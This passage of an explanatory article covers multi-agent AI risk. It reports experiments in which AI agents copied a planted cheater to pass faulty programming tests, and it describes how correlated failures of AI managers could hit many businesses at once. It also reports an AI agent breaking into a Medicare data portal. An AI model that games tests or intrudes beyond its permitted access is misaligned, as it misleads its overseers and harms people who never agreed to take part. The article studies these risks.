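Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12 percent.

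Some results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. We therefore don't know how often cheating would start by itself in a company, or whether it would spread in other work, like sales or accounting.

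### Why tests of single agents miss this

Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would measure cheating at 7 percent and might expect about 7 cheats from a company with 100 agents. If those agents could see one another's accepted work, there might be more than 90. The test would be accurate, but it would not include the accepted work that changes how the agents behave.

Testing one agent also can't show whether failures will happen together. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an AI manager with a 1 percent chance of placing a ruinous order in any month. If the failures are independent, about 10 shops will fail each month, and almost never more than 20. If all the managers use the same model and react to the same false news, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 in one month. A trial of one shop would find the same 1 percent risk in both cases. Suppliers and banks can cope with 10 failures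 a month, but perhaps not with 1,000 at once.

Small trials also limit the harm an agent can do. The Wall Street Journal's agent could lose only the $1,000 it had. Agents with wider access can harm people who never agreed to take part, as OpenAI's reports of misbehaviour show. Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October 2026. In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the government didn't learn of the breach until September.

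Published incidents show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed safely. To estimate the risk for a whole economy, a forecaster would also need to know how many businesses rely on the same few models, which of their agents can see one another's work, and how quickly a person can stop them.
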